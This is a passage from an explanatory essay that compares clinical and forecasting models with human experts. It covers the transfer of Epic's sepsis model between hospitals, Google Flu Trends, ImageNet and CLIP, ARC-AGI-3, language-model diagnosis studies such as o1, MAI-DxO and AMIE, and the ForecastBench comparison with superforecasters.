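
The new version did better than the old one everywhere, and its results were close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. So a model can be moved between hospitals without failing as the first version did. The study cannot show how much local training helped, because all four systems used it and Epic had also changed other things.

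A cutoff still does not transfer from one hospital to another. If Michigan copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would miss many of the patients that a cutoff of 14 catches. The base rate of sepsis also matters, and at MetroHealth it was less than a third of Oregon's. If a model had the same sensitivity and specificity at MetroHealth as in Oregon, only 8% of the patients it flagged there would have sepsis.

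Most of the alerts are also still false. Counting every alert, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

None of these studies shows whether doctors would have done better. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom every doctor missed does not appear as a case. When they looked only at the period before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model's AUC fell by no more than 0.03, much less than in Dutta and colleagues' study. This suggests that the model can identify sepsis before doctors suspect it, but it doesn't measure how accurate the doctors were.

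In a fair comparison, nurses and doctors would estimate each patient's chance of developing sepsis before seeing the model's score. If a hospital had been recording these estimates in early 2020, it could have compared how much the accuracy of the staff and the model changed when the pandemic arrived, since the staff were also facing an unfamiliar disease.

### Google Flu Trends and ageing models

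In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks to appear. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system missed the unusual flu outbreak of 2009 and, after an update, overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

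Part of the problem existed from the start, because Google had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, and some terms were bound to match by chance. Some of the matching terms were about high school basketball, which is played in winter, during flu season. Conditions also changed later, partly because Google kept changing its search engine. When it began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, people could end up searching for flu without having it.

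Lazer and colleagues found that projecting the CDC's two-week-old figures forward was more accurate than Google's system, and that combining the two was better still. The failure is weak evidence against statistical rules in general, because a simpler statistical rule did better. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, looked for the same kind of decline more widely. They trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather, and tracked their errors over time. The models got worse in 91% of cases. Different types trained on the same data could get worse at different speeds, so the decline depended on the type of model as well as the data.

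The 91% figure covers older kinds of model that nobody retrained, and it does not show how large the typical decline was. The study also did not compare the models with people. An experienced stock analyst or hospital planner may rely on old patterns for just as long. But an analyst keeps receiving news, so a fair comparison would use a model that is also updated.

### People and image classifiers on the same photographs

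ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and for years it was the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original, although a casual viewer would hardly notice a difference between the two.

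In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether the new photographs were simply harder. They trained five people to use the 1,000 categories and gave them both sets, allowing more than one correct answer when a photograph showed several things. The people did about equally well on both sets, while every classifier did worse on the new one. On the 590 categories of objects, people were 4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier on the old set and 10 points more accurate on the new one.

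This is good evidence that those classifiers failed in a way that people did not, but it comes from only five people. The gap was also smaller on the full test, which includes many dog breeds that most people cannot tell apart. The people had been looking at objects all their lives, while most of the classifiers had been trained on little except ImageNet.

Broader training data removed much of the gap. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, together with the text that accompanied them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared it with an ordinary classifier that was equally accurate on ImageNet:

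| Test | Classifier trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet photographs | 76% | 76% |
| New photographs, same procedure | 64% | 70% |
| Objects in unusual positions and places | 33% | 72% |
| Sketches | 25% | 60% |

Nobody could have predicted from scores on the original test which model would recognize a sketch. But the internet is full of sketches, so CLIP's training data probably included many of them. The broader data may have helped mainly by making fewer images unfamiliar, rather than by improving how the model handles unfamiliar ones. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who just needs a model to recognize sketches, but it does to someone preparing for a change that nobody has recorded yet, because training data can't include examples of it.

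*Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people with 52 models on images that were blurred, converted to greyscale or otherwise altered. The best models matched or beat people on most of the tests, although the people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. The models still tended to fail on different images from those people got wrong, so a person checking such a model cannot assume that it will make mistakes only on images that look difficult to people.

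### Games without instructions

A test of how AI systems handle unfamiliar cases has to use tasks that are not in their training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, designed ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. The test, described in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of small computer games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the games that count towards the score are secret.

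The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. They sent the other games back for changes. The 100% figure is therefore partly a result of how the designers chose the games, though six or more people solved many of them.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs, compared with a fairly typical person who completed the level:

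score for a level = (person's actions / system's actions)²

If the person took 10 actions, a system that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 50 scores 4%. The Foundation counts efficiency because a system could otherwise win by trying every possible action, without understanding the game.

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as a typical person. A model that completed every level just before that limit would have scored about 4%, so the models had failed to complete most levels.

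That changed within six months. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a second setup, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The March results were therefore not proof that learned systems cannot handle new problems.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the software compresses long histories. With the model set to medium effort, these changes raised the score from 38.6% to 98.4%. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that similar changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

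The second setup is arguably closer to the conditions under which people played, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the second setup as proprietary software that rival developers cannot use, so the standard setup is better for comparing companies. Under either setup, a low score can reflect the test setup as well as the model's ability to learn.

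ARC Prize reports that Astra turned what it saw into logical rules about how each game worked and used them to plan. One would expect this of a system that learns causes by intervening, since Astra could press a key, see what moved and revise its rules. At least in these games, Astra apparently supplied a theory of what to try, which Felin and Holweg argued AI systems could not do.

It is unclear how new the games were to the models. The Foundation believes that developers had already trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests, deliberately or not. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on one of those puzzles, its reasoning used the test's own colour code, which nobody had given it. A developer could likewise generate practice games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation tries to prevent this by making the secret games different from the public ones, but it cannot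 inspect all of a model's training data.

The games also leave out much of what makes changed conditions difficult for hospitals. As Live Science notes, they are closed puzzles in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The player sees that result at once, and a bad move loses only some points. A doctor facing a new disease may wait weeks to learn whether a treatment helped, cannot repeat it on the same patient, and may not realize at first that anything has changed. ARC-AGI-3 players know from the first move that the game is unfamiliar, whereas the sepsis model received no signal in 2020 that conditions had changed and could not run experiments to detect it.

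### Remedies and their limits

External validation, or testing a model somewhere other than where its developers built it, would have revealed the first sepsis model's weakness early. After the Michigan study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente called for such tests before hospitals adopt commercial models, Fierce Healthcare reports. But a test in one hospital is weak evidence of how a model will perform in another, as the range from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems shows. Results can also become outdated, since even a perfect study of the sepsis model in 2019 could not have shown what would happen in April 2020. And validation helps only if someone acts on the results. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

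Monitoring can catch later changes. A hospital can count alerts every day and investigate any sudden jump. Checking whether the alerts are still correct takes longer. Suppose a hospital gets 50 alerts a week and 25% of them are normally correct. It expects 12 or 13 correct alerts, but chance alone will often move the number up or down by three. If accuracy drops to 20%, the expected number is 10, which is within that usual variation. After ten weeks, the hospital would have seen about 100 correct alerts instead of the expected 125, a difference that is hard to blame on chance, but staff would already have dealt with about 400 false alarms.

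Acting on the alerts can also distort the count, because an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed near their earlier level after the hospitals switched to the new version, which is reassuring. But the hospitals had been using the old version until then, so there was no recent period without alerts for comparison.

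Retraining on recent patients can fix a model even when the relation between facts and outcome has changed, but it needs enough patients whose outcomes are known. Dutta and colleagues' hospitals trained the second sepsis model on about 250,000 visits over five months. The two smallest hospitals in the group later had only 102 cases of sepsis between them in almost half a year, too few to train a complicated model reliably on their own. They could use data from larger hospitals, but only by assuming that those hospitals' patients are similar to theirs. In the first weeks of a new disease, even large hospitals don't have enough patients with known outcomes.

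Retraining can also preserve a mistake. It would do so at van Amsterdam and colleagues' hypothetical cancer centre, because the old model had already changed who got treatment and so shaped the new records. Such records are useful only to someone who knows how the old model affected them. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests a more lasting solution, since a system that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned what causes what, but it does not give hospitals a way to get such a system.

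The last remedy is for the model to abstain, or give no answer, when a case is too unlike those it learned from. Epic does something similar with the second sepsis model, advising hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, because it found them unreliable. This left between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases without a usable score before sepsis began. Doctors had to find these patients without the model, and the AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 do not include them.

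Abstaining works only if a case looks unusual. A program can flag a patient whose temperature is outside the range in its records, but it cannot detect that an ordinary fever and cough now usually have a different cause, or that the lack of a marijuana conviction means less once police stop making such arrests. A judge who reads the newspaper would know that the arrests had stopped, though she might still misjudge how much difference it makes.

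## Language models against doctors

The sepsis model computed a score from each patient's measurements. A language model can read nurses' and doctors' notes, list diseases that might explain the symptoms and suggest what to do next. But it has learned mostly from text, and it never examines the patient. Defenders of expert judgment would expect this to be a serious handicap, because doctors spend years learning what illness looks and sounds like.

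Researchers have mostly tested language models on combining facts that people have already gathered.

### Emergency patients in Boston

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran one such test on 76 real patients who had come to the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They compared o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two fully trained specialists in internal medicine. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that the patients were picked at random from those who came during a two-week period and were then admitted to a medical ward or intensive care.

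The model and the two doctors read the same text from the patient's record at three stages:

- triage, when a nurse decides how soon a doctor must see the patient: age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis
- after the emergency doctor's evaluation: the history, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning
- on admission: the admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan

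At each stage, they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other specialists read the patient's whole record, including later visits, agreed on the true diagnosis, and then graded the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the true diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis). A list counted as a success if it scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

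The graders did not know who had written each list. The researchers had put all the lists in the same format and spelled out abbreviations. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
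| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients, nine more than the first doctor and 13 more than the second. By admission, its lead over the first doctor had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The model may have had its largest advantage at triage because a good list of possible diagnoses at that stage depends heavily on knowing which diseases, common and rare, bring people with a given complaint to hospital. Medical texts contain much of that knowledge.

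Both sides had the same facts, as Meehl wanted, so the result is good evidence that o1 combined them at least as well as these two doctors. It does not show that o1 could have managed without doctors, because a nurse had already talked to each patient, and a doctor had examined them and decided which tests to order. An admission note also often names the disease that the admitting team suspects, so some of the 82% at that stage probably comes from recognizing a correct diagnosis already in the note. The two doctors had the same help, so the comparison is fair, but all the percentages are higher than they would be from raw observations.

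The doctors in the comparison had not met the patients. Someone at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, or hear how much distress he is in. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out such signs, so it compares the model with doctors who lack the advantage that defenders of expert judgment claim for them. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to ask the treating doctors for their own lists of possible diagnoses at each stage, before anyone saw the model's.

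The study has other limits. It covers one hospital, and the two graders gave a list the same score only 54% of the time before they discussed their differences. The true diagnosis came from the record, so if a patient had a disease that nobody tested for, a list that included that disease would get no credit. Because the hospital had admitted every patient in the study, the results cannot show whether o1 would recognize someone who could safely go home. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency staff are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

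### Experiments with written cases

The same paper reports five experiments that tested a September 2024 preview version of o1 on written cases. In the largest, the model received 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult diagnoses for doctors to learn from. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of the cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. On 101 of the cases, it did better than doctors did in an earlier study. In 136 cases, the researchers also asked which test to order next, and graders judged the answer correct 87.5% of the time.

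The journal's cases are available to anyone who trains a model, so the model might have memorized some of the answers. It was right in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later. The difference could easily be due to chance, but judging from the percentages, only 34 cases were published later, too few to rule out a substantial effect of memorization.

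Three other experiments gave these results:

| Task | o1-preview | Doctors with their usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out the reasoning in 20 teaching cases: perfect scores | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (specialists), 16 of 72 (trainees) |
| Deciding what to do next for patients in five cases: median score | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnosing six cases: median score | 97% | 74% |

The six diagnostic cases have never been published, so the model cannot have memorized them. But with so few cases, even the gap between 97% and 74% falls just short of statistical significance. The doctors' scores in all three rows came from earlier studies, and graders this time scored only the new model's answers, so more generous grading could explain part of each gap. The first row also measures how well someone writes down their reasoning, which could favor a language model that produces a full page in seconds over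 a busy doctor who reasons well but writes little.

In the fifth experiment, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. Their answers varied much more than the model's. This variation resembles the noise that Kahneman and his co-authors describe, but the experiment compares hundreds of people with one model answering the same question 100 times. It would be fairer to ask one doctor the same question repeatedly, or to compare the group with many different models.

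In 18 of the teaching cases, earlier researchers had listed the dangerous diseases that a doctor must not overlook. The model's first list typically included 92% of them, not significantly more than specialists, trainees or the older GPT-4 included. This is the result most closely related to patients' safety. The 2024 version of the paper still called the model's performance "superhuman", but the published version dropped the word.

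The test in the second row of the table measures decisions about care, as does a similar one run by Google. According to Nature Asia (2026), Google's researchers compared their medical system, AMIE, with 21 family doctors on managing illnesses in test scenarios. AMIE matched the doctors' overall reasoning about care, chose more precise treatments and tests, and followed guidelines better. Recalling a guideline is enough when the guideline fits the patient, but helps less when a patient has three diseases whose guidelines conflict. A score for following guidelines also would not reward a doctor who was right to depart from one.

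### Microsoft's simulated patients

Doctors must also decide which facts to gather. Microsoft built its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, to do this. It starts with a brief description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. The journal *Science* published the results on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

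*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests doctors and AI systems on simulated patients based on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One case starts with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and has not improved on antibiotics. The doctor or AI system can ask about her travels, order a scan or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals only the information requested. Another language model marks the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5. A mark of at least 4 counts as correct, because the treatment would then be largely the same.

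MAI-DxO is software that makes an existing language model play five roles. One role ranks the most likely diseases, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third lists arguments against the leading diagnosis, a fourth flags wasteful tests, and a fifth checks the others' work for mistakes.

The 2026 study added 325 patients from an emergency department. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

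| Cases | MAI-DxO | General doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Microsoft also estimated that the system's tests would have cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests.

The doctors could consult reference materials, but each worked alone. Specialists and teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that the comparison included neither. Medical Economics notes that in the 2025 version the doctors also lacked their usual resources, and they got only 20% of the journal cases right. The rise to 36% suggests that access to references helped considerably, though other differences between the two groups of doctors may also have contributed. A hospital would want to know how the system compares with a general doctor who can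 phone a specialist.

Most of the accuracy seems to come from the language model itself. On the journal cases, GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a short instruction and no panel of roles, at an estimated $8,400 per case. Adding MAI-DxO raised accuracy by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000. The newer GPT-5.5 gained more from MAI-DxO, rising from 72% to almost 87%, according to Inc. Russia. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO.

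Errors in the answer key may make it hard to improve on such scores. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed cases have errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on them. A system that scored higher would probably be repeating some of the hospital's mistakes. The reviewed cases may not have been typical, but the figure is a reason to give little weight to small differences between good systems.

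MAI-DxO showed skill at choosing what to find out, but the simulation also makes gathering facts easier than it is in a hospital. Patients forget symptoms, hide their drinking and describe pain in confusing ways, while the Gatekeeper answers in clinical language. If a player orders a test the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Doctors who checked 508 of its answers flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate and found that none gave away the diagnosis. But the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it generates a result, and real tests are sometimes misleading.

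The journal cases also have an unusual mix of diseases. The same symptoms are much less likely to mean a rare disease at a family practice than in the journal, just as a positive test in the earlier example was less likely to be right at a family practice than at a hospital clinic. A doctor used to family practice may do badly on the journal cases because she rightly expects common diseases. A model that does well on them might order too many tests at a family practice. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, and the doctors did better on those and the gap was smaller.

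### Altered questions and incomplete lists

Other studies suggest that high scores can overstate what language models understand. Bedi and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers". Someone who had worked out the diagnosis should notice that it was missing and choose the new option. All six models became less accurate, with drops of about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, about 38 for Llama 3.3, and amounts in between for o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. One explanation is that the models had partly learned which answers usually go with which questions.

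The researchers did not give the altered questions to doctors, who might also have done worse on them. On an ordinary question with four options, a doctor only has to see that the right answer is better than the other three, but on an altered question she has to reject all three remaining answers. If she can tell that a wrong answer is wrong 90% of the time, she will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though her knowledge of medicine is the same. To show that models rely on familiar patterns more than people do, researchers would need to find that models lose more accuracy than doctors on the same questions.

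The two models that lost the least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. The result casts less doubt on the Boston study because its model, o1, is of the same type, and because the patients' records offered no answers to choose from. All six models are well behind current ones.

In *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks*, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that 21 models were strong at naming the final diagnosis but weak at listing the diseases that a doctor should consider before reaching it. In the Boston study, o1 was strong at listing possible diagnoses, but Brodeur and colleagues asked only whether the list included the disease that the patient turned out to have, which is much easier than giving a complete list. If a doctor ought to consider five diseases, and a model has an 85% chance of including each one,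 it will include the true one 85% of the time but all five only 44% of the time, assuming that the omissions are independent.

An incomplete list matters because doctors often have to rule out a dangerous disease before they know the diagnosis. Someone with chest pain may have only a pulled muscle, but a doctor who never considered a heart attack took a serious risk. A model that is good at final diagnoses but poor at listing all the possibilities would be most useful late in a case and least reliable early. The Boston results at triage suggest the opposite, although the finding about diseases that a doctor must not overlook fits Rao and colleagues' results better. Researchers could test which pattern is right by giving doctors and models the same early cases and scoring both for the true diagnosis and for dangerous omissions.

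*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage* (2026), the largest of these studies, covers 39,375 emergency patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Doctors assigned each patient one of five levels of urgency on arrival, and seven language models later did the same from the records. The two best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the doctors 61.7% of the time. A fast version of GPT-5 did poorly on every measure.

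These figures measure agreement with doctors, so no model could have scored better than the doctors. If a doctor underestimated how ill someone was and the model did not, the study counted that as the model's error. The doctors had also seen the patients. A second doctor's ratings from the same records would show how much disagreement is normal, and the patients' outcomes would help show who was right. Even so, disagreement in almost four cases in ten is a good reason not to let these models set priorities in an emergency room without further testing.

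### Doctors with a model's help

For now, hospitals are more likely to give a language model to doctors than to replace them with one. Two randomized trials led by researchers at Stanford tested this with written cases. Some of the doctors could use GPT-4, and the others had only their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and internet searches. Goh and colleagues studied diagnosis in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) and decisions about care in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Brodeur and colleagues used the same cases later, and they give the median scores from both trials:

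| Task | Doctors, usual resources | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: 6 cases, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Decisions about care: 5 cases, 92 doctors | 34% | 41% | 42% |

The improvement was statistically significant only in the trial of decisions about care, where doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case than unaided doctors, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking longer. In the diagnosis trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored only two points higher than unaided doctors, while GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher, so they would have done better by accepting its answers.

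The diagnosis result agrees with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people who choose among a model's answers usually do worse than the person or the model alone, whichever is better. The result for care is more encouraging, possibly because questions about what to do next have several good answers. A doctor can add the model's suggestion to her plan without giving anything up, whereas in diagnosis she may have to abandon a theory she already believes. With so few cases, the difference between the trials could also come from the particular cases or from how researchers scored them.

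A more accurate model may not help much if doctors do not know when to trust it. The preview version of o1 scored 89% on the same five cases about care, more than twice GPT-4's score, but nobody has shown that doctors using it would score close to that. In a randomized trial from 2026, certified diagnostic software did not make doctors more accurate.

These trials tested what doctors wrote about imaginary patients. They could not show whether a doctor using a model would spend less time talking to a real patient, or would stop looking for other explanations after reading the model's confident answer.

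### From correct diagnoses to healthier patients

A better diagnosis helps patients only if it improves their treatment, so a study that counts only correct diagnoses can make a model look much more useful than it is. Suppose a model leads doctors to the right diagnosis sooner in 12 of 100 emergency patients. Eight of the 12 might already be getting the right treatment, because doctors start antibiotics for several kinds of serious infection before they know which one it is. The other four would get a different treatment, and perhaps one would avoid lasting harm. But the model's longer list of possible diseases might also lead doctors to order unnecessary scans for ten patients, one of whom might have a bad reaction to the dye.

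The next studies involve real patients. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel tested AMIE in urgent-care visits while doctors watched in real time, and that *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same Boston hospital. UA.News reports that patients who agree will interact with the system alongside their normal treatment, and that researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions.

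The study will test whether the system can get useful facts from people who are ill, worried or confused, which the simulated cases could not test. It is a sensible first step, because no patient's treatment has to depend on an unproven system. But if the recommendations do not affect treatment, the study cannot show whether they would make patients healthier.

To find that out, hospitals would need the kind of randomized trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, in which some doctors see the model's suggestions and others work as usual. Assigning whole departments or weeks to each group would be better than assigning individual patients, because a doctor who learns something from the model while treating one patient may use it with another who is supposed to get ordinary care. The researchers should count deaths, lasting harm, return visits, missed emergencies and unnecessary procedures.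 They should also record what the doctors learned at the bedside and whether it led them to reject the model's advice, to show when examining the patient makes a difference.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of patients normally die within 30 days and the model reduces this to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole departments instead of individual patients would raise that number. The trial should also include several hospitals, since Epic's sepsis model did much better in some places than in others. By the time the trial ended, developers would have replaced the model with a newer one. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing a way of using the model, such as showing doctors its second opinion before they admit a patient, and letting hospitals update the model on dates set in advance.

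## Language models against human forecasters

The patients in the Boston study already had their diseases when o1 read their records. A forecaster has to judge what will happen, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. If learned models capture only the patterns in the data they were trained on, they should forecast badly whenever the future departs from those patterns.

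Many tests use material that a language model may have already read, such as published medical cases. Forecasting also avoids this problem, provided the model makes its prediction before the event. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives this as one reason to test models on forecasting. Researchers who test a model on past events have to make sure that neither its training data nor its web searches contain the answers.

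Superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, are also a higher standard than the people in most of Meehl's comparisons. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. They also regularly find out whether their forecasts were right, unlike parole boards.

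### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Bastani and his co-authors work, runs a test called ForecastBench. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions, and entrants give a probability for each. A program writes half of them, the "dataset questions", from public statistics. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will kill or wound at least 100 uniformed personnel by a given date.

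In the main contest, entrants also see the market's current forecast. On a prediction market, that forecast is the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 36 cents means roughly a 36% chance. Entrants may search the web and combine several models.

The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's own score. Suppose an event happens after a forecaster gave it 80% and the market gave it 60%:

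(0.8 − 1)² − (0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12

A negative result means that the forecaster did better than the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how all the entrants did. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 on the 2024 questions and an older model scored 0.12. On this year's questions, the older model scores 0.16 and a new system scores 0.12. The older model's result suggests that this year's questions are harder by 0.04, so the new system's adjusted score is 0.08, the same as the superforecasters' score. But if the older model did worse because its knowledge was out of date, the adjustment would make the new system look better than it is. To limit this problem, the institute excludes models from the calculation once their training data are more than a year old.

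### The claim of parity

In autumn 2025 the superforecasters still led, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of December 2025 to January 2028.

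The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

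A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the tested direction 41% of the time. So the data give no good reason to think that their accuracy differs, but they don't prove that it is equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

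These systems do more than recall their training data. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a similar system, from the company FutureSearch, whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It put the chance at 7%, because halving colds would require treatments against more than 200 viruses, quick approval and widespread use for a mild illness. These are sensible causal reasons, but they don't prove that the estimate is right.

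### Good Judgment's objections

*Not So Fast* presents objections from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The first is that the baseline is two years old and comes from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals, so the baseline probably understates what a team could do.

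A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post objected that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of the superforecasters' answers, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. This matters less now that the leading AI systems also combine several forecasts.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports other objections from superforecasters whom the institute surveyed. Some pointed out that the people and the AI systems had answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Others noted that with so many entrants, one would eventually pass the human mark by luck. If 100 systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each had an independent 3% chance of appearing better, at least one would appear better 95% of the time. By July, 17 entries ranked above the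 superforecasters on dataset questions. That looks like too many for luck, although the entries had answered many of the same questions, so a lucky run could have helped several at once.

The superforecasters also said that success on many questions, such as those on weather, sports and finance, depends more on access to data than on judgment. Good Judgment adds that the same is true of some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Someone who needs an inflation forecast won't care whether it came from judgment or a large database. The objection matters more to a government trying to predict whether an unfamiliar regime will collapse, because there may be few comparable cases to look up. The benchmark also can't yet score its longest questions, such as whether a person will walk on Mars by 2030.

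### Did anyone beat the market?

Good Judgment's last objection is that AI systems may simply copy the market. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), an analyst writing as Dominus compared every entrant with the market. Of 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

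That comparison is slightly harsh on entrants. The market price that the institute subtracts is from the day forecasts are due, ten days later than the price shown in the question. The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because entrants with web access can look it up. But an entrant who copied the price in the question would score a little worse than the market. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entrants did no better than such an entrant would have.

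Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with average Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's, respectively. Each result is statistically significant when tested alone. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two alone because others had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for doing well on largely the same questions.

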